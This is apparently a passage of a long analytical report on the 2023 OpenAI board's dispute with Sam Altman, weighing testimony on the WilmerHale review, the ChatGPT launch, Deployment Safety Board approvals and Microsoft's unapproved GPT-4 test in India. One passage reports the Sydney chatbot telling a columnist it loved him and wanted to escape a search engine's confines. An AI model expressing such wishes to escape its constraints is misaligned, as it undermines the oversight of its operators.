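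Gold and Delouya reported in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* that when Molo cited the former directors' accusations, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was not aware of the accusations. He called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal" that was "very public" and "very painful". He also criticised how the board handled it, and WilmerHale's findings support that criticism.

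"I do not think so" is less than a flat no, but that doesn't mean much. Witnesses under oath avoid absolute statements about their whole careers, and it is sensible to ask to see testimony that the other side's lawyer is paraphrasing. Altman also had a lot to lose, because Musk wanted the judge to remove him from OpenAI's board.

Altman's most relevant answer was that he had not been trying to deceive the board and that there had been misunderstandings. If true, this defeats the charge of lying, but the information could still have been wrong, and "misunderstandings" suggests that some people came away believing something false. The former directors could accept his account of his intentions and still maintain that they did not have accurate information about the safety reviews. They do not accept it, and their real dispute with Altman is over his honesty.

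Taylor also testified, but the testimony DW reported was about a takeover offer for OpenAI from a consortium led by xAI. By then, a court order had limited what OpenAI's witnesses could say about the WilmerHale review.

### Can anyone check the review?

OODAloop wrote in 2024 that OpenAI had published a summary of WilmerHale's findings but not the report itself. According to *Investigative report labels OpenAI's Sam Altman a sociopath*, a Techstrong article relaying The New Yorker's investigation of April 2026, WilmerHale had produced no written report. Six insiders claimed that this was a deliberate way to suppress the allegations about Altman's integrity.

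The insiders' theory about the motive is an anonymous accusation, reported second-hand. The claim that no written report exists is more plausible, since OpenAI's summary mentions only that WilmerHale "briefed the Special Committee several times". An inquiry can be thorough without producing a written report, and companies facing lawsuits have ordinary reasons to avoid creating one. But without a report, even sympathetic outsiders have nothing to compare OpenAI's summary with. OpenAI has responded, in the summary and again in The Economist, by stressing the number of documents and interviews and the former directors' cooperation. This is a good answer to the charge that the lawyers did not look hard enough, but it does not help anyone check what they found.

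Critics also object to who received the findings. Fortune (2023) wrote that Altman had "secured a more favorable board" along with his return. During the trial, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had been instrumental in choosing the new directors. According to Wang, Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and described Microsoft's role as an effort to stabilise OpenAI. Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist that the former board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve.

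Both accounts of how Taylor and Summers were selected could be true. The former directors did agree to the new board, but they negotiated it while nearly all the staff were threatening to leave. The more serious problem is that Taylor and Summers had a reason to prefer a mild conclusion. They had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, and if WilmerHale had found that he lied about safety, they would have had to consider dismissing him again and risking the same revolt. There is no evidence that they pressed the lawyers for a mild conclusion.

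Musk's lawsuit opened the review to outside scrutiny only slightly. In July 2025 Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the firing. Eslinger (2025), in *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit*, reported that Hixson considered them relevant to Musk's charitable trust and fraud claims, and MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025) gave a similar account. In October, MLex (2025) reported, Judge Gonzalez Rogers upheld another Hixson order requiring Sutskever to produce his memo about Brockman. Both orders concerned records of the firing, and they do not establish that Musk's lawyers ever obtained WilmerHale's interview notes or its advice to the committee.

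In February 2026 Musk asked the judge to keep the review from the jury. According to PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm’s OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026), his lawyers argued that OpenAI wanted to present a one-sided summary while limiting their ability to examine the review's scope and independence. They feared that jurors would defer to a prominent firm's reputation instead of judging the facts. They also complained that OpenAI was publicising the firm's conclusions while keeping the rest private under legal privilege, the rule that keeps a client's confidential communications with its lawyers out of court.

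In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Gonzalez Rogers granted most of what Musk wanted. She allowed OpenAI's witnesses to say that the company had consulted lawyers about the firing, but not that a prominent firm had carried out an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied. She also saw no basis for admitting the press release that announced the results. Allowing more, she wrote, "would require a mini-trial on the investigation itself".

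She did not find that the review was biased or wrong. But because of her ruling, OpenAI had to defend Altman's honesty at trial without its best evidence, while Musk's lawyers could still question Toner about the essay she and McCauley had written. The ruling also means that no court has tested WilmerHale's conclusions, so anyone relying on them has to trust the firm and the two directors who hired it.

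### The employees' letter

Taylor also argued in his statement to the podcast that "over 95% of employees" had asked for Altman's reinstatement. Fortune (2023) reported that 700 had threatened to leave. They included the researchers who built and tested OpenAI's models, and they saw far more of the company's daily work than the three outside directors did. If Altman's leadership had caused an obvious safety emergency, many of them should have noticed, so their letter can reasonably be counted as some evidence that there was none.

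But the signatories knew very little about the board's case against him. When they signed, on the Monday after the firing, the directors' only public explanation was the phrase about candour. Sutskever had sent his memo only to the outside directors, and Murati did not want to explain her part to her own team. An engineer might know how GPT-4's safety testing had gone but not what Altman had told the directors about it. We therefore can't tell from the letter whether what he told them was accurate.

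The staff also had reasons to sign that had little to do with Altman's honesty. Late that Sunday, Microsoft had announced that he and Brockman would lead a new research team there, so OpenAI might soon have lost most of its staff if he did not return. Toner told the podcast that employees heard they had only two options, his immediate return or the company's destruction. She said some expected to make money from a planned share sale, others loved their teams or needed their jobs, and some were afraid to oppose him. She did not sign the letter and has an interest in discounting it, so her account is weaker evidence than the signatories' own would be.

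Sutskever's case is more informative because he did sign the letter, three days after voting to fire Altman. He said he regretted the decision and supported Altman's return. Yet at the trial he testified that he had spent months collecting evidence of what he called a pattern of deception. Murati, who had supplied most of his screenshots, signed too. They were only two of the 700 signers, but they knew more about the allegations than almost anyone else who signed, and they could want Altman back without believing he had been honest.

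According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam thought the directors had meant well and made a wrong but not unreasonable decision. He also thought they then owed everyone involved a clear and convincing explanation. If the directors had shown the staff the memo's section on the DSB, the letter would be much better evidence about safety, whatever the staff then decided.

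## What the board was told about the launch of ChatGPT

The former directors' best-known complaint is that they learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. Three of the six outside directors at the time have now said that nobody at OpenAI told them the launch was coming, though it is less clear how much this matters.

"The board did not know" could mean that the outside directors had no idea OpenAI was building a chat product, that they knew about the product but not its launch date, or that nobody asked them whether releasing it was a good idea. The evidence is stronger for some of these readings than for others.

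### What the outside directors knew beforehand

Before ChatGPT launched, the directors had seen a more advanced model. Toner mentions in a deposition from Musk's lawsuit, quoted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), that the board saw a demonstration of GPT-4 in the summer of 2022. ChatGPT first ran on GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model. It seemed to Toner that D'Angelo began to take his duties as a director more seriously after the demonstration, because the technology was advancing.

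It is less clear whether the directors had seen GPT-4 working as a chatbot. Heath also quotes a draft of a book that Nadella was co-writing in 2023. It describes a dinner at Bill Gates's house on 24 August 2022, where Altman secretly demonstrated to Microsoft's leaders "a forthcoming release of ChatGPT powered by GPT-4". The draft probably uses the name ChatGPT in hindsight. If it is otherwise right, Altman showed Microsoft a conversational assistant that summer, so OpenAI's own directors may well have known, in general terms, that the company was working on a chat product.

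Toner is much clearer about the launch itself. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that she repeated at the trial that she had learned of it from screenshots on Twitter. Toner, who had been a director for only about a year, said the lack of notice did not surprise her because she was used to the board not being well informed.

McCauley's testimony agrees with Toner's but has less detail. In her deposition, a lawyer asked whether Altman's failure to inform the board before ChatGPT's release was one of the incidents behind the firing, and she answered "Yes." The question already contained the accusation, and her answer doesn't show how she learned of the release. TechCrunch also reported from her testimony that Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT publicly.

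Even if the directors did not know about the launch, someone could have asked them earlier how OpenAI should release its newer models. The three directors' complaints, as reporters have quoted them, are about the launch and do not rule out such a discussion. If there was one, it would weaken the complaints somewhat.

Piedmont Exedra's trial report *Musk v. Altman* could mislead readers about what the board did not know. It says Toner worried that the board had no advance knowledge of the release of "ChatGPT-4", and it puts her remark about being used to an uninformed board in the same passage. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) connects that remark to the launch of ChatGPT, as The Verge's reporters did. Piedmont Exedra seems to have merged ChatGPT's launch with Microsoft's later use of GPT-4. The GPT-4 demonstration makes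 it unlikely that GPT-4 surprised the directors in the same way.

### Zilis's testimony

Zilis made the complaint most forcefully, testifying on 6 May 2026 that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" that such a "massive thing" could happen "without any semblance of board communication". According to Robertson and colleagues, she said this was the first concern about Altman she had raised internally.

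The directors presumably complained at a board meeting after ChatGPT's launch. Khaleej Times gave a shorter version of Zilis's statement, in which the board voiced concern about "releasing ChatGPT" while the company was preparing for the launch. That would mean the directors knew in advance, which would contradict Toner. The fuller quotation makes this unlikely, because Zilis was complaining about something that had already happened, and hardly anyone would have called ChatGPT a "massive thing" before it came out. AIChief's *Zilis says she had concerns about Altman*, which reposts an entry from The Verge's live coverage, reports her saying that nobody discussed the release with the board and that the subject came up at a board meeting.

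"Entire board" can't be literally true either, because Altman and Brockman were members and are unlikely to have complained about their own failure to inform it. She probably meant the outside directors, but she was still speaking for D'Angelo, Hoffman and Hurd, who might have put it more mildly. Hoffman also sat on Microsoft's board, so he may have had other ways of hearing about OpenAI's plans.

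OpenAI's lawyers had good reasons to attack Zilis as a witness. She has four children with Musk and works for his company Neuralink. According to *How a mother of Elon Musk’s children became a key witness* (Gold, 2026), she was originally his co-plaintiff in the lawsuit but dropped out before the trial. Musk's lawyers represented her in court. After Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, she asked him by text whether he would prefer that she stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI "to keep info flowing", and he said he would. At the trial, she denied that passing information to him had been part of her job as a director.

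Her candour with the board was also in question. Her first two children with Musk were born in 2021, but she did not tell Altman and Brockman that he was the father until July 2022, when a news outlet was about to report it. Robertson and colleagues noted that her answers on the stand often differed slightly from her deposition. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy said, "Your long-lost memories have since been recovered," when she remembered messages she had previously not recalled.

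Zilis had left the board before the firing, so she had no vote to defend. She considered Altman a friend and sent him a message of support when the board removed him. According to Brockman, other directors had wanted her off the board because of her connection to Musk, and he and Altman had voted to keep her (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial*). Piedmont Exedra reports that Eddy's cross-examination concentrated on Musk's dealings with the other founders, and does not list ChatGPT among the main points.

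Her testimony that the directors had no notice matches what Toner and McCauley have said, and it seems reasonable to believe. She is not a wholly independent witness, because Toner's interview had made the story famous two years earlier. Her phrase "extreme concern" deserves more caution, because it describes other people's reactions and she used it more than three years later, in a case where she had a side.

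The most useful detail Zilis adds is that the directors complained at the time. If they did, Altman knew from some point between the launch and her departure in 2023 that they expected to hear about releases like this one. He could plausibly call the first silence a misunderstanding, but after a complaint that explanation gets weaker with each further silence. The board's minutes or emails from that winter would be better evidence of the complaint than anyone's memory in 2026.

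### The research preview defence

If Altman had told the directors about the launch, OpenAI could have rebutted Toner with a single email, but its first replies in May 2024 didn't address the point. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* noted that Taylor's statement to the podcast didn't address her specific claims. Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter* reported that a company spokesperson, when asked for comment, pointed to the same statement. This is only weak evidence that she was right, because Musk had sued OpenAI that February, and a company in litigation has reason not to argue over individual incidents.

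Altman's testimony two years later was also general. He would not concede that the old board had fired him for lying, and The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that he blamed miscommunication instead. Miscommunication is a plausible description of the ChatGPT episode, but in this account he did not apply it to the launch.

People outside the company have made a more specific case for Altman. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Helen Toner ex OpenAI board member*, suggests that ChatGPT may not have seemed important enough to report to the board if nobody expected much of it. The post cites reporting in The Atlantic that OpenAI had presented ChatGPT internally as a "low-key research preview". It also cites Andrew Mayne, a writer who had worked at OpenAI, as saying that GPT-3.5 had been publicly available since March 2022 through the company's API, which lets developers build OpenAI's models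 into their own software.

The way OpenAI launched ChatGPT supports this. *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*, a Bloomberg story in the *South China Morning Post*, describes a relatively quiet release, with OpenAI simply calling ChatGPT a model that "interacts in a conversational way". ChatGPT became a huge hit over the following days and weeks. According to Lopatto, Altman testified that 2023 was "the beginning of the inflection", when it became clear that OpenAI would need much more computing power.

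Even a filing by Musk's lawyers, which Heath quotes, partly fits the defence. The lawyers alleged that Microsoft had told Altman OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to secure the next $10 billion investment, which suggests commercial pressure to release products. But they also said that Nadella urged Altman, after ChatGPT became a hit, to launch a paid version. If OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to meet a revenue target, it would presumably have had a way to charge for it from the start.

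The defence therefore gives a good reason why Altman did not ask the board to vote on the launch, but a much less convincing one for why he did not email the directors, which would have taken almost no effort.

Mayne's point about the API also leaves out who could use the model. ChatGPT gave the general public direct, free access to technology that had mostly reached people through software developers. Some risks, such as people relying on false answers, depend heavily on how many people use a model and how well they understand it. Similarly, a drug company's directors might not expect to hear about new packaging for a prescription medicine, but they would probably expect to hear that the company was about to sell the same medicine without a prescription.

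A commenter on the forum post suggested judging the omission against what the board normally discussed. Leaving out a research preview like ChatGPT would be unremarkable if the directors met rarely and talked only about whether OpenAI could pay its bills, but it would look strange if they heard about trivial matters.

The testimony gives a rough idea of what reached the board. Zilis voted on Microsoft's investments in 2021 and 2023, and the directors considered a proposed power deal with the fusion company Helion, in which Altman and Brockman had stakes. They also discussed conflicts of interest at length and saw GPT-4 before its release. These were mostly large transactions and questions about the board itself, so a low-key product launch could easily have seemed too minor to raise with the directors. But the GPT-4 demonstration shows that OpenAI could brief them on unreleased technology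 when it chose to.

Confidentiality could be another excuse. Hoffman had recently helped to found Inflection, a competing AI company, and Heath quotes messages from October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out, in which Sutskever told Altman that he felt betrayed by this. Zilis was close to Musk, who had long planned a rival, according to OpenAI's lawyers. Altman might understandably have been wary of giving either of them a launch date. But in the same exchange Altman called Hoffman "generally a good board member", and he had voted to keep Zilis. Caution about those two also would not explain why he did not tell Toner or McCauley. When a director has a conflict, the usual remedy is to exclude them from the relevant briefing and brief the others.

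### Whether Altman owed the directors notice

It is unclear whether OpenAI's bylaws, or any procedure the board had adopted, required the company to notify the board of product launches in 2022. In their quoted remarks, Toner, McCauley and Zilis complained about being kept uninformed but did not name a rule Altman had broken.

ChatGPT apparently did not need review by the Deployment Safety Board, so the panel's role does little to support either side's account. The panel could still have reviewed ChatGPT voluntarily, but whether it did is also unclear. Even if it approved the launch, the outside directors would not have known unless someone told them.

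The board's past practice favours Altman in one respect. If Toner was already used to hearing little, then keeping quiet about ChatGPT was normal at OpenAI, and a chief executive may reasonably think directors accept such silences if they have not objected to them. Toner testified, however, that the episode led her to believe Altman was "not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". This is a milder charge than dishonesty, and the silence over ChatGPT is reasonable evidence for it, although a busy chief executive's neglect could also explain a single incident.

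The best argument that Altman owed the board notice comes from its mandate, which McCauley described in her testimony as being able to "oversee the for-profit underneath us". Oversight does not require approving every product, but the directors could not judge well whether the business was serving the mission without knowing what it was releasing.

Launching even a harmless product could also affect the mission. Zilis testified that in OpenAI's early years the founders believed it was important not to "ignite an arms race" in AI, because a race would bring powerful systems sooner and leave less time to make them safe. She was defending Musk's idea of hiding the work inside Tesla, so her account of the founders' views was hardly neutral. Still, ChatGPT's success put heavy pressure on OpenAI's competitors to release their own chatbots. Directors who took the mission seriously would have wanted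 a chance to ask about that risk before the launch.

Altman's defenders can reply that nobody at OpenAI foresaw the pressure, so a briefing would have described a minor research preview and the directors would probably have let it go ahead. This may be true, and it limits the harm done by not telling the board, but it also shows a problem with letting management decide which launches are important enough to mention. OpenAI's executives judged ChatGPT to be minor and were badly wrong about its effects. The outside directors, who had no chance to disagree, might have been just as wrong.

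Nobody has produced a false statement by Altman about the launch of ChatGPT, so he can be faulted only for what he left out. Whether that was a failure depends on what one thinks a safety-minded board should be told. Advance notice of a major public release of an AI system seems a modest requirement, even if the board does not vote on the release and the underlying model is already on sale.

The launch is weak evidence that Altman was dishonest. It is better evidence that the outside directors had no dependable way of finding out what OpenAI was about to release, and relied on Altman or his staff thinking to tell them. The former directors never claimed that they dismissed Altman only for failing to mention a research preview, which would have been an overreaction.

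## The GPT-4 approvals and the Microsoft test in India

Toner's complaint about OpenAI's safety processes went further than her complaint about ChatGPT, because she said Altman had given the board inaccurate information. She gave no specific example in May 2024, but journalists have since described two incidents from the winter of 2022 to 2023 that she may have had in mind. In one, Altman reportedly told the directors that the DSB had approved three features of GPT-4 when it had approved only one. In the other, Microsoft gave an early version of GPT-4 to users in India without the DSB's approval, and Altman did not mention it at a board meeting.

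If the account of the approvals is right, Altman said something untrue, whatever he believed at the time. The complaint about India is that he left something out, so it matters much more whether he knew about the test. Microsoft has conceded that the India test happened, but the account of the approvals comes from one reporter's book.

### Three features and one approval

The reporter is Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, which ran an excerpt from *The Optimist*, her book about Altman, in spring 2025, some weeks before the book came out. Al-Sibai wrote in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that Hagey drew on dozens of interviews with insiders. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* (2025), a summary of the excerpt on DeepLearning.AI's website, reports that in "winter 2022" Altman told the board that OpenAI's joint safety committee with Microsoft, which must be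 the DSB, had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. It also reports that Toner asked for the records and learned that the committee had approved only one.

"Winter 2022" could mean the beginning or the end of the year, but Altman almost certainly made the statement in December or soon afterwards, before the public had seen GPT-4. Toner remembered the board seeing a demonstration of the model in the summer of 2022, and OpenAI released it the following March.

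The summary gives neither the exact date of the meeting nor the names of the features. The names would help, because an enhancement could be as mild as a longer memory or as consequential as the ability to act on other websites for a user. It would also help to know whether OpenAI released the two unapproved features before the DSB approved them. If it waited, Altman's mistake did no harm outside the boardroom. If it didn't, the directors were relying on an approval the DSB had not given.

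The statement was serious in either case, because directors who hear that a safety panel has approved a feature have little reason to ask more. If Altman had said that the DSB had approved one feature and not the other two, somebody would probably have asked what was delaying them and whether OpenAI intended to wait. Toner could raise those questions only because she had checked what Altman told the board against the records.

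By Hagey's account, Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved all three features, not that they were exempt from review. If so, OpenAI also can't excuse his statement by arguing that the features were exempt, which it could argue about almost any new feature because the companies never published the DSB's thresholds.

### How well supported the story is

In *OpenAI #12* (2025), Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, lists the story among the excerpt's key facts, and TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025) includes it among the board's discoveries. Both summarise Hagey, as does DeepLearning.AI, so the three add no evidence beyond her excerpt.

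None of them names the person who told Hagey about the approvals. Toner is the obvious candidate because she asked for the records, though she could have told other directors what she found. Her podcast interview made the same complaint in general terms ten months before the excerpt came out, so she did not take it from Hagey's book. But if she was Hagey's source, the interview and the excerpt come from the same witness.

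Up to seven people besides Altman and Toner could have heard what he said, since the board probably had nine members that winter. Zilis, who later testified for Musk, was one of them if she attended. The Verge's live coverage, by Lopatto and her colleagues, includes Zilis's concerns about ChatGPT and Helion but nothing from her about the approvals. She may have missed the meeting, or Toner may not have told her what the records showed.

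It is more surprising that Musk's lawyers did not make more of the approvals. If Altman told his board that a safety panel had approved something and the records showed otherwise, that would have been a nearly ideal example for them. Yet when Field and Lopatto (2026) summarised the trial evidence on why the board removed Altman, they listed the startup fund, the quarrel over Toner's paper, the warnings from Murati and Sutskever, and ChatGPT. Live blogs leave a lot out, so the lawyers may have raised the approvals without the blog mentioning it. They may also have lacked the DSB's records, or found them less clear than Hagey's story suggests. The omission should somewhat lower one's confidence in the story.

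The allegation is easier to believe because it is unusually specific, includes a number that can be checked, and could be refuted with documents that two companies should have. Toner could also compare Altman's words with the records herself, whereas most of the directors' evidence against him came through Murati's screenshots and Sutskever's memo. It seems more likely than not that Altman told the board something about the approvals that the records did not support, though his reasons are less clear.

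### Could it have been an honest mistake?

The best innocent explanation is that Altman misunderstood what the DSB had approved. By OpenAI's account, GPT-4 was the first model to qualify for review, so in the winter of 2022 nobody had much practice with the process. Toner's remark that the panel's methods became less slapdash over time also implies that they were fairly slapdash at first.

A careless process could have produced this error in several ways. The DSB might have approved one feature on the understanding that similar ones could follow, or its members might have informally agreed to all three before anyone did the paperwork. Someone on Altman's staff could also have wrongly told him that the review was finished. If the members had agreed informally, Altman's statement would have been more accurate than the records, although Toner evidently did not see it that way.

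These explanations are plausible, but if the features were controversial, a careful chief executive would have checked before speaking about them, or at least said that he was not sure. The error also made OpenAI look more thorough than it was. A merely careless person should sometimes make the opposite mistake and tell the board that a finished review is still going on. We have only one example, though, and directors who were building a case against Altman had no reason to remember errors of the other kind.

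Altman's response after Toner found the discrepancy would be the best evidence of his intentions, because someone who has made an honest mistake usually corrects it in front of everyone who heard it. The summaries of Hagey's excerpt end with Toner's discovery, so they don't show whether he did. By Toner's account, he always had an innocuous explanation, so he presumably had one for this, and she kept working with him for most of another year. Toner testified that the directors didn't ask for his side of the story before the vote.

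Mowshowitz drew a much harsher conclusion from the excerpt as a whole. He argued that either the directors had a duty to fire Altman or they were lying about what had happened. The approvals show at least one other possibility, which is that Toner could have reported the records accurately while Altman had repeated something he honestly believed. The directors might then have had good reason to demand written reports from him but much less reason to dismiss him.

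Altman has answered the accusation of dishonesty only in general terms. At the trial he said he regretted "misunderstandings," which could include confusion over approvals. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked him about the claim that he had lied about safety processes, but in KTVU's account neither man mentioned the three features.

OpenAI's reply to Toner's interview was no more specific. In Fortune (2024) the company said it was "disappointed that Miss Toner continues to revisit these issues" and pointed to the WilmerHale review. OpenAI was answering a general charge and could hardly have rebutted the particular one, because Hagey's excerpt had not yet appeared.

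### What Microsoft released in India

In February 2023, while the new Bing was behaving strangely in public, a Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". Microsoft's code name for its chatbot was Sydney. Under that name, the chatbot told New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and wanted to escape the confines of a search engine, Fortune reported.

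Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* (2023) reported that Microsoft was publicly testing at least one version of the chatbot in India in November 2022, three months before Roose used it, and that its problems were already evident.

Microsoft had also begun to use GPT-4. Altman had shown the model to Microsoft's leaders that August, if the draft of Nadella's book is right. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), which relays a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 through Bing in India in 2022, making people there the model's first real users without their knowledge.

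A complaint from November is not enough to identify the chatbot as GPT-4, because Microsoft had been testing older models in India for two years. The dates do fit, and Mowshowitz treats the chatbot people complained about that month as GPT-4.

GPT-4 needed the DSB's approval before its first release or downstream deployment, and the test in India did not have it. Putting GPT-4 inside Bing looks like just the kind of downstream deployment the rule described. Microsoft could have argued that a limited test was not a release, but that is a weak argument for a test on members of the public who had not agreed to take part.

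The breach may have been an honest mistake. Microsoft already had a chatbot running in India, and an engineer there may have seen the change to GPT-4 as an upgrade to an existing test. A rule that depends on someone noticing a "first release" is easy to break when only the model behind a product changes. This is a guess, and it doesn't fit well with Madhyamam's report that OpenAI had advised against the test, because anyone at Microsoft who received that advice would have known the change was not routine.

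### Microsoft's statements

Microsoft made its public statements about India and the DSB over several years, and they are hard to follow unless read side by side.

| Date | What Microsoft said | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | It had begun testing chat in India in late 2020, using "earlier models" | Semafor |
| October 2023 | It had used the DSB's review process for "several frontier models, including GPT-4" | Microsoft's paper for the British summit |
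| June 2024 | The India tests did not involve GPT-4 | Frank Shaw, a spokesman, to The New York Times, as relayed by Madhyamam |
| Later | It had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India | Madhyamam, which puts this after April 2026 |

The February 2023 statement may have been true, because it was about when the tests began and did not specify which model Microsoft was using by the end of 2022. The October 2023 statement was probably also true, in the sense that GPT-4 did eventually go through the DSB. But by the time Microsoft cited GPT-4 to the British government as an example of the process working, it had already given the model to users in India without the DSB's approval.

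Shaw's denial was false. He was responding to a June 2024 article by Roose about a group of nine current and former OpenAI employees. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes the article's opening, where Roose wrote that the group was exposing "a culture of recklessness and secrecy" at the company. Shaw may have passed on what colleagues told him. If so, Microsoft's own spokesman still didn't know which model the company had used in India some eighteen months after the event, which makes it easier to believe that Altman had not found out within a few weeks.

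The date of Microsoft's admission is the least certain entry in the table because Madhyamam's account is second-hand and could be mistaken. If Microsoft corrected itself sooner, its conduct looks somewhat better, but it used GPT-4 in India either way.

### Was the test dangerous?

Nobody has reported that the India test hurt anyone. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified that the risk was not huge but the precedent mattered.

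Campbell is a good witness on this point because she worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, was there during the test, and gave some testimony that did not help Musk, who was paying for the lawsuit. According to Sarkari Forms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* (2026), which reposts a Business Insider report, she testified that Musk's company xAI probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI did. She had also signed the employees' letter calling for Altman's return, because she feared that without him the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would be even less committed to safety. Seeing Microsoft bypass the DSB may have contributed to that view, although the report does not connect the two.

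OpenAI's lawyers tried to show that Campbell had little to do with the case. One asked whether she had any idea how she had ended up in the courtroom, and withdrew the question when Musk's side objected. Lopatto, reporting for The Verge, wondered much the same thing, since Campbell had been neither a director nor an executive. That is a fair objection to using her testimony as evidence of what Altman told the board, but it doesn't undermine her assessment of the risk, which was part of her job.

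Mowshowitz thinks the test did much more damage. He argues that the chatbot's behaviour entered the training data of later models, which companies train on text from the internet, and so "plausibly had permanent effects on all future AIs". But the conversations that spread around the world were mostly from February 2023, after Microsoft had opened the new Bing to more people. Hardly anyone noticed the complaints from India at the time (the rest of Windows Central's headline is "and no one noticed"). If Sydney did influence later models, the India test probably contributed very little.

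The early complaints from the test were a warning. If anyone had passed them to OpenAI's directors, the directors could have asked Microsoft to fix the chatbot before February, though Microsoft might not have listened. Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that reducing the chatbot's inaccurate and strange answers might take time, and that Microsoft had gone ahead.

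### What the board heard, and what Altman knew

The directors found out by chance when an OpenAI employee told McCauley informally about the test after a board meeting. Altman had not mentioned it during the meeting. DeepLearning.AI's summary of Hagey's excerpt also reports that Altman failed to tell the board. Two separate investigations, Hagey's in 2025 and The New Yorker's in 2026, therefore agree on this point, though both could have got it from the same former directors.

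The New Yorker's account of the India test probably rests on interviews or on documents that haven't been described publicly. Tech Brew wrote that the investigation drew on the Sutskever memos and on more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei, now head of the AI company Anthropic, kept while he worked at OpenAI. Amodei left around the end of 2020, well before GPT-4 existed, and the memos' section on the DSB, as far as the public knows, is about GPT-4 Turbo. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, told the magazine on the record that the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

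McCauley's sworn testimony is less useful than it should be because the press garbled it. According to the Business Insider report that Sarkari Forms reposted, she said Altman wrongly claimed that GPT-4 Turbo did not need a safety review "before its launch in India". OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, about a year after the India test, so the reporter seems to have merged two incidents. The Mendocino Voice covered her deposition in more detail than most outlets and reported nothing from her about India.

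The published evidence doesn't establish that Altman knew about the test when he met the board. Mowshowitz writes that he "allowed" Microsoft to launch it, but this seems to be Mowshowitz's own interpretation. DeepLearning.AI's summary of the same excerpt reports only that Microsoft ran the test and that Altman failed to tell the board. Madhyamam's account is more favourable to Altman, reporting that Microsoft acted against OpenAI's advice and did not tell OpenAI's leaders "at the time".

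If OpenAI advised Microsoft against the test, as Madhyamam reported, someone at OpenAI knew that Microsoft was considering it. That person may have been an engineer or a member of the DSB who never told Altman. "At the time" could also refer to the day the test began, in which case Altman may have learned about it in the weeks before the meeting. By the end of the meeting, at least one employee knew about the test and thought it important enough to raise with a director. It would be slightly odd if staff were discussing the breach while the chief executive, who managed the relationship with Microsoft, had heard nothing. But staff at large companies often know things that the chief executive doesn't.

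A message to Altman about the India test, sent before the meeting, would show that he knew. The lawyers in Musk v. Altman had access to many of OpenAI's messages, and press coverage of the trial does not mention such a message. That is only weak evidence that none exists, because the judge did not want a trial about AI safety and nobody was obliged to look for one.

Molo asked David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, a hypothetical question about complaints that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 without the safety review. "If the CEO is withholding that information, it's a big problem," Schizer replied. His answer applied only if Altman knew about the test, and Schizer did not know whether he did.

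### Whose breach was it?

Altman's defenders can point out that Microsoft broke the rule, which is a good defence against the charge that OpenAI was reckless. On the reported facts, OpenAI's staff gave the right advice and Microsoft ignored it.

But that is a poor reason for not telling the board. The DSB was the main safeguard OpenAI had described for how Microsoft released its most powerful models, and this incident showed that Microsoft could get around it. Directors responsible for the mission needed to hear about that even more than about a slip by OpenAI's own staff, whom Altman could instruct to do better. The board was also about to vote on Microsoft's next investment, announced in January 2023 and reportedly worth $10 billion. A director who knew about India could have asked for a clause making the DSB's decisions binding on Microsoft while OpenAI still had bargaining power. McCauley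 may have passed on what an employee told her in time for that vote.

Altman could have told the board in a sentence or two at the meeting that Microsoft had run a test in India that the DSB had not approved, and that OpenAI was finding out why. If he knew about the test, he could not argue that it was too minor to mention, as he could with ChatGPT, because a partner's breach of a safety agreement is important whether or not the model turns out to be harmless.

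If Altman didn't know about the India test, he wasn't hiding it, but he had told the board that same winter what the DSB had and had not approved. If he hadn't heard that Microsoft had bypassed the DSB altogether, he was poorly informed about its work, and the directors could not safely rely on his assurances about it. Poor information is the simplest innocent explanation because it would account for both his wrong answer about the approvals and his silence about India. The directors think he knew in both cases and told the board whatever would cause the least trouble.

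Neither reading fits all the evidence. If Altman meant to deceive the directors about the approvals, he was rash to make a claim that Toner could disprove by asking for the paperwork, unless he was confident that nobody would ask. If he was simply out of touch, one would expect many questions and apologies once the breach came to light, but Hilton remembered people ignoring it.

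## The claim that GPT-4 Turbo needed no safety review

In 2023 Altman made another disputed statement about the DSB. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, says he told her that the company's lawyers had decided GPT-4 Turbo did not need DSB review. She has described the conversation under oath, so this is probably the best-supported allegation about safety reviews.

### What Murati testified

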